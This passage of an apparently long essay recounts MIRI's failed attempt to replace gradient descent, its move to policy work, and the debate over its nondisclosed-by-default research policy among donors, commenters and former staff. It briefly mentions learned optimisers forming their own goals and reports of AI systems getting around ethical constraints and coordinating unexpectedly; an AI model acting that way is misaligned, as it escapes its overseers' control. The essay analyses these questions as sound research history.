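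Soares was hopeful partly because the new approach had helped him solve the original version of the "tiling" problem, which concerns trustworthy successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

The research was also easier to staff, because MIRI believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Applicants needed roughly the ability of a top Google programmer, but did not need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. MIRI found most of its recruits through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops, and ran eight of them in 2019.

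MIRI had added only two research staff in the year since it set its goal of adding ten, before the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett joined in November 2018 (MIRI 2018). By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. Its annual spending had grown to around $6 million, nearly three times the 2017 figure.

Not all of the new staff worked on the new research. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, worked on ways to align systems trained by machine learning. Kmett wrote that he mostly worked "around the edges" of MIRI's projects, looking for obstacles he could remove, and that some of what he wanted to do needed more outside feedback than closed research allowed. He later became head of software at Groq, which makes chips for running AI models.

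### Betting against gradient descent

In April 2017, MIRI had reasoned that if AGI was near, it was more likely to share features with present-day machine learning. By November 2018, its largest research effort aimed to replace gradient descent, the central method of that field. The two positions are compatible if systems trained by gradient descent are nearly impossible to align, because research on making them safer would then achieve little, however likely they were to be built. MIRI (2017) had come close to this view when it warned donors how hard it would be to align most kinds of AGI after the fact.

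Even on that view, the plan needed a lot of time. MIRI had to find an alternative, develop it far enough to be useful for AGI, and persuade the leading developers to adopt it before they reached AGI by the usual route. Those developers would have little reason to switch to a slower or less capable method unless they already shared MIRI's fears. Soares wrote in the same post that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. A search for a different foundation was poorly suited to that case. He stressed that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, so it was reasonable to bet on having more time, though their views had been moving toward shorter timelines.

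Some readers doubted the technical idea too. Charlie Steiner, commenting under Bensinger's post, wrote that any model able to recognise cats will be complicated, and he was sceptical that a different kind of model could avoid this. The best he could suggest was to build the model from reusable pieces, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. He noted that some successful neural networks work well because they don't try to make each unit stand for something a person would recognise. This is a serious objection to the hope for transparency, since much of the complexity comes from the task and would remain with a different method, and nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its researchers had an answer.

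John Maxwell, another commenter, supported the goal of deconfusion but thought MIRI was adding to its own confusion by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it to mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and often used quite different algorithms.

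He was right that "optimisation" has two senses, but Soares's argument about evolution depends on the difference between them. Soares feared that optimisation in the first sense, such as training a network to reduce its error, would produce an optimiser in the second sense, with goals of its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, gave the two levels separate names. The objection is stronger against the plan to replace gradient descent. A more transparent way of searching for good solutions would not automatically make the resulting agent's goals transparent, and Soares did not explain in public how MIRI would get from a transparent search to transparent goals.

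### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He felt less confused each week, and gave the example of realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. According to MIRI, he was disappointed to have spent so much time on his own confusion and had hoped for more exciting results by then, but he expected some "reasonably soon".

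A year later Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on the approach as their main focus. "That project has, at this point, largely failed," Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update (2020). He was unsure whether the cause was the way MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment would be. MIRI said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the research back and looking for new approaches.

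It matters which of the three causes was to blame, because another group might succeed with the same idea if MIRI had carried out the work badly, but trying again would be a waste if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not tell, since the details were unpublished. In 2019, Soares offered feeling less confused as the main evidence of progress, but the results he expected did not come. This suggests that the feeling was a poor guide to whether results were on the way.

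MIRI did not close the programme at once. Some of its staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others tried to rescue the research, since many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more optimistic about other groups' approaches. They considered supporting a range of projects, committing to something entirely new, or reusing parts of the old theory in another form.

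The embedded agency work produced more visible results. In 2020 Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a mathematical framework in which the division between an agent and its environment depends on how one describes a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for an agent whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year.

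MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He dated the change to 2023. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff and made it seem more plausible that AGI would need few or no new ideas. In an internal poll in late 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

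This reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares wrote that it was not trying to influence or persuade anyone and was "only aiming to directly make research progress". One staff member disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should do more technical work to support regulation. MIRI kept a smaller research programme and, according to MIRI (2024), was setting up several teams for the new strategy by the end of 2024.

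The search for an alternative rested on the premise that an AGI built like today's systems would be too opaque to align, which is still disputed. Gradient descent has produced models that usually do what people ask, even though their developers cannot fully explain how they work. *What just happened* suggests that some research on the insides of neural networks could lead to a much deeper understanding, but a commenter there pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around ethical constraints and coordinating in unexpected ways. Good behaviour in current models is evidence against the strongest form of Soares's claim, but he was talking about systems so capable that people could no longer rely on checking what they do.

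## Nondisclosed by default: the argument, the responses and the later record

In the November 2018 post that described its new research, MIRI also announced a policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only". MIRI would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

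In 2017, MIRI had provisionally kept only some exploratory projects private. The new policy covered most of its research, and Soares set no review date. Staff had previously published results by default, but now they needed a reason to do so.

MIRI had been cautious about publishing for years. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes in the post, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved no practical engineering. One of MIRI's supporters said the decision to release it took almost six months. Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities, knew of something MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010 and had apparently never released.

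### Soares's reasons

Soares wrote that he was only describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person. His first concern was speed, because he wanted MIRI to understand alignment well enough for rigorous safety engineering by the time AGI arrived. He believed the research would go faster if staff did not have to explain it to outsiders or defend hunches they could not yet put into words.

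He also thought outsiders would miss little. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He apologised for his own academic papers, which he said did a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about. He preferred to wait until the ideas were simple enough to pass on, as Faraday's were after Maxwell put them into equations. That is a fair reason not to spend months polishing rough notes for publication, but a weaker reason to withhold notes that already exist, since sharing those takes little time.

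For that, he relied more on the risk that MIRI's research would help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained the risk by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its answers, and the errors can build up without the user noticing. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. For example, if a number is between 3.99 and 4.01, its square root is between about 1.9975 and 2.0025. But this takes more computation, so nobody could use the method to speed up neural network calculations. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to build on them.

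Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. It cannot sort pictures of cats on its own, though, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might bring AGI closer. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind an insight was, because its consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. MIRI could not take back a published result, but it could publish a withheld one later or show it only to groups it trusted.

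He conceded that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because developers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into more capable systems. He still did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines. That is reasonable, but it means his two main reasons are strongest in different circumstances. Haste matters most if AGI is near, but any result would then have to reach developers quickly to be of use. The risk of helping capabilities research matters most if AGI is decades away, when MIRI would have time to explain itself.

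Soares also reported that the fear of helping capabilities research was inhibiting MIRI's own staff. Many of them shied away from new ideas unless they had already done the hard work of thinking through where those ideas might lead. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process. Researchers, including Soares, said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later.

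The evidence for this is self-reported, and Soares did not compare what people produced in open and closed settings. A retreat also removes ordinary distractions, which could produce the same feeling. MIRI caused part of the inhibition itself by encouraging its researchers to be conservative. Soares wrote that many ideas close to alignment counted as potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless". Secrecy may therefore have relieved a problem that MIRI's caution had made worse.

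He expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.
- Keeping secrets would cause social problems and extra administration.

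MIRI planned to work hard to offset the recruitment problem. Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and thought MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks in full. He thought MIRI could now accept them because money was less scarce than before and it no longer saw outreach as its strength. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up the research significantly.

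### Responses from researchers and the press

In a comment on Bensinger's LessWrong post linking to the announcement, Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but thought it made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress. He was persuaded by the argument about focus, which Soares had treated as a minor consideration. Soares had observed that early scientific work often came from solitary people and that startup founders found it useful to work in secret. Pace added a passage by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own judgement. But Grothendieck was describing his formative years, after which other mathematicians welcomed him and he learned how they worked, so his example supports a period of solitude better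 than a standing policy.

David Manheim recognised the inhibition that Soares described. In biosecurity, people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks because the discussion could give someone the idea. Manheim said that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". His comment supports Soares's account of the psychology, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous MIRI's results were, because biosecurity researchers can often name the attack that worries them, while MIRI was guarding against uses of its work that nobody had yet identified.

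Donald Hobson thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they had the ability and to start thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI put material online once it was confident the material was safe, even as rough scraps, since dedicated readers would get through them. This is a good answer to the point about half-formed ideas, because it takes MIRI hardly any writing time, but it does not help with results whose safety MIRI could not judge. MIRI's own remedy was to meet people in person. It had taken six interns and 30 summer fellows in 2018, but a programme of that size reaches far fewer people than a website.

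Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact and accept correction, said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had admitted that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely someone else was to find the same thing independently. John Maxwell thought separate efforts might keep safety teams from all missing the same fatal flaw. He noted that NASA has had three teams write the same software independently so that a majority vote can catch one team's mistake. The analogy holds only if someone eventually compares the results, which requires MIRI to disclose its own.

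The same is true of failures. A later essay, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, called the secrecy understandable but complained that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out. This became a bigger problem once the new research had failed, because other researchers could have saved time by knowing which approaches had not worked. It is hard to believe that all of them were too dangerous to describe.

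Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online for free before any review. Its reporter called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. Jack Clark, then its policy director, thought MIRI's step useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. The policy was awkward as an experiment, though, because outsiders could observe several of its drawbacks but only MIRI could see whether it achieved its main intended benefit, faster research.

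### What donors could judge

Larks stopped giving money to MIRI in December 2018 after many years of donations, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's already large budget and reserves. From the outside, a group with valuable secrets looks much like one that has produced nothing, or one that enjoys believing its secrets are exciting. Larks also saw a danger in refusing to fund secret work, because researchers might then publish hazardous results to get funding.

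Larks considered a solution in which large donors would read the private research and vouch for it to smaller ones. MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement. An endorsement could have shown that the research existed and that somebody outside MIRI took it seriously, but it might not have settled whether the research was any good. Even after Daniel Dewey's long study of MIRI's theory, he and Soares disagreed about its value.

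The argument resumed at the end of 2019, when Larks again felt unable to donate in good faith and pointed out that talented teams have often spent years in isolation on pointless work. A long-standing MIRI supporter replied that publication had never provided much of a check, because most of academia and industry had ignored the published papers. The supporter added that the few outsiders who engaged with them, such as Paul Christiano, already said they did not see why the approach would work. The supporter trusted MIRI because of how its leaders reasoned about AI risk in general, and reading its technical papers had rarely changed that view.

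Another reader pointed out an important exception, the favourable review of logical induction that had helped secure Open Philanthropy's large 2017 grant. The supporter agreed, and so wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years.

MIRI's progress reports also mattered to this supporter, because without them donors might discover after five years that MIRI had long considered its research doomed. Soares did announce the failure, but until then donors had no independent way to check his reports.

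A MIRI-funded researcher proposed judging the organisation only by its public output and treating the private work much like a charity's overheads. A donor can do this without trusting anyone. But by 2019 the unpublished projects were MIRI's largest research effort, so the public work would have had to be very good to justify the whole budget.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) gives some idea of the policy's financial effect. The campaign raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI listed this as one of eight possible causes of the shortfall, along with lower cryptocurrency prices, changes to American tax law and chance, since between one and four large donors strongly affected the total each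 year. Soares was therefore right that secrecy would cost MIRI some donations, but MIRI did not know how much each cause had contributed. It still started 2020 with enough in reserve for more than a year and could go ahead with most of its plans to grow.

### Secrecy inside MIRI

MIRI agreed that an exception to the policy was reasonable for Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI. He announced that his research would stay public by default because he thought it depended on collaboration with other safety researchers and the machine learning community. He would still review each result for possible harm before publishing it.

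A commenter under his announcement said that, in general, a project should be public if everyone involved thought it obviously should be, and that nobody should have to go through a bureaucratic process. According to the commenter, the policy was meant to free researchers from pressure to decide about publication too early, and MIRI would not overrule their considered judgement. This sounds much milder than the closed rooms Soares had described, where people could relax because it was so hard for anything to get out. The two descriptions could both be accurate if MIRI let some projects stay open from the start and kept others firmly closed, as Hubinger's case suggests.

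Another commenter there worried that people who did accept secrets might find it so tiring to avoid letting something slip that they would stop taking part in public discussion. The commenter also worried that these people could not give the true reasons for some of their beliefs. That is a serious drawback for an organisation whose warnings about AI depend on other people being able to examine its reasoning.

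Jessica Taylor, who had led the AAMLS agenda and left in 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about research as its leaders' timelines shortened. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected nonprofit that runs workshops.) She said MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a person on a secret project might have to reveal that there was one. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

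Taylor also said that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the question could make it come sooner. She linked this atmosphere to her severe mental health crisis in October 2017. A psychiatrist who commented on her account disputed the link and blamed the influence of a different social circle.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him on some points. His examples were her description of his ideas about how AI could end the period of risk, and her reading of some of Yudkowsky's tweets. Neither example was about the rule against asking colleagues what they were doing.

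Other readers debated that rule. One thought it made no sense to stop MIRI's own researchers from talking freely, since they understood the danger better than almost anyone. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, to limit the damage when somebody eventually makes a mistake. Another objection was that the rule hid only who was working on something secret, and nobody could learn anything useful about AI from that. The comparison with intelligence agencies justifies hiding technical details from some staff, but it does little to support a ban on asking.

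Taylor's account covers the period when secrecy at MIRI was still provisional. She left well before November 2018, so her account cannot show whether the rule was still in force under the later policy. If it was, MIRI was giving up part of the policy's purpose, since Soares wanted researchers to be able to share ideas with one another before anyone had assessed the risks. Taylor also doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, though she allowed that disillusionment might have influenced her view.

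### The 2025 fundraiser

The question of what MIRI had produced came up again during its 2025 fundraiser, when one reader asked for a concrete list of its outputs and spending over the past several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested that MIRI could still give the number of hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was still running. Donors would then have had some information about how MIRI used its money, without MIRI revealing any technical ideas.

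A MIRI employee replied that people slightly overestimated how much work MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier because of that fear, but it had a different reason for not publishing exhaustive lists. It wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It hoped for donors who were comfortable with that, and the employee thought that people who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

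The reader was not satisfied. Other charities also change direction and run very different projects, and they still have to tell donors which ones worked and how they know. Asked for examples, the employee gave a personal opinion and stressed that it was not MIRI's official position. The clear successes were the agent foundations research, whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about AI risk by Yudkowsky and Soares. A research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. (This was not the research that MIRI began in 2017.)

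Outsiders can read both successes on this list, so neither is evidence that secrecy made MIRI's research more productive. The employee also said that past projects were little help in predicting how future ones would go, because MIRI intended to keep trying new things.
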